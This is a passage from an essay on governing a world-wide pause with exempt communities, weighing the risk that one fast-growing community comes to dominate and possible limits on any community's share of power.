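Defenders see an advantage over a general pause, because exempt communities would be trying many things at once. If one community regretted an experiment, the rest of the world could learn from it without having taken the risk.

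The greatest weakness is that an exempt community could come to dominate the others without doing anything on the list. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's output and grows by 5% a year, while everyone else follows more cautious rules and grows by 1%. After about 118 years, it would produce half of the world's output. Other communities would feel pressure to drop their own rules to keep up, and the exempt one might become too strong for the authority to stop.

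Max Ramsahoye describes a similar balance in what he calls meta-utopia, a world of many cultures. The boundaries between them are open enough for people to move and for morality to progress, but protected enough to prevent a hostile takeover. If the boundaries fail, one expansionist culture could spread until there are no others. But a culture can also take over through growth and persuasion, without any hostile act.

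Defenders could add to the list a limit on any community's share of the world's power. The limit would have to take effect well before one community could defy the rest. It would also raise the same problem as MacAskill's population limit, because a community that grew by attracting people would have to start turning them away. Alternatively, defenders could leave growth unrestricted, forbid only conquest and coercion, and rely on other communities to copy whatever worked. A general pause would then last only as long as most communities wanted to keep it.
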